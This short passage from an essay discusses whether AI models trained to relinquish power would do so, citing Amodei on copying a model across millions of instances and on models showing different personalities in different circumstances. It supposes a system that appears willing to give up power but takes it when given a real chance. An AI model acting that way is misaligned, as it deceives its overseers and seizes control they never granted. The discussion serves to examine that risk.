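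The rarity of these exceptions among humans matters less for AI, though, because a company can copy a system it likes. Amodei expects the computers that train a powerful model to be able to run millions of instances of it. Even if only one person in ten thousand had the right temperament, a company that managed to train a model to share it could give it to every copy. Human writing describes rulers who stepped down as well as rulers whom only an army could remove, and a model learns from both. But a company would copy a mistake just as widely. Amodei warns that models can show different personalities in different circumstances, so a company might believe it had trained a system that would give up power, as Washington did, and learn otherwise only when the system had a real chance to take power.
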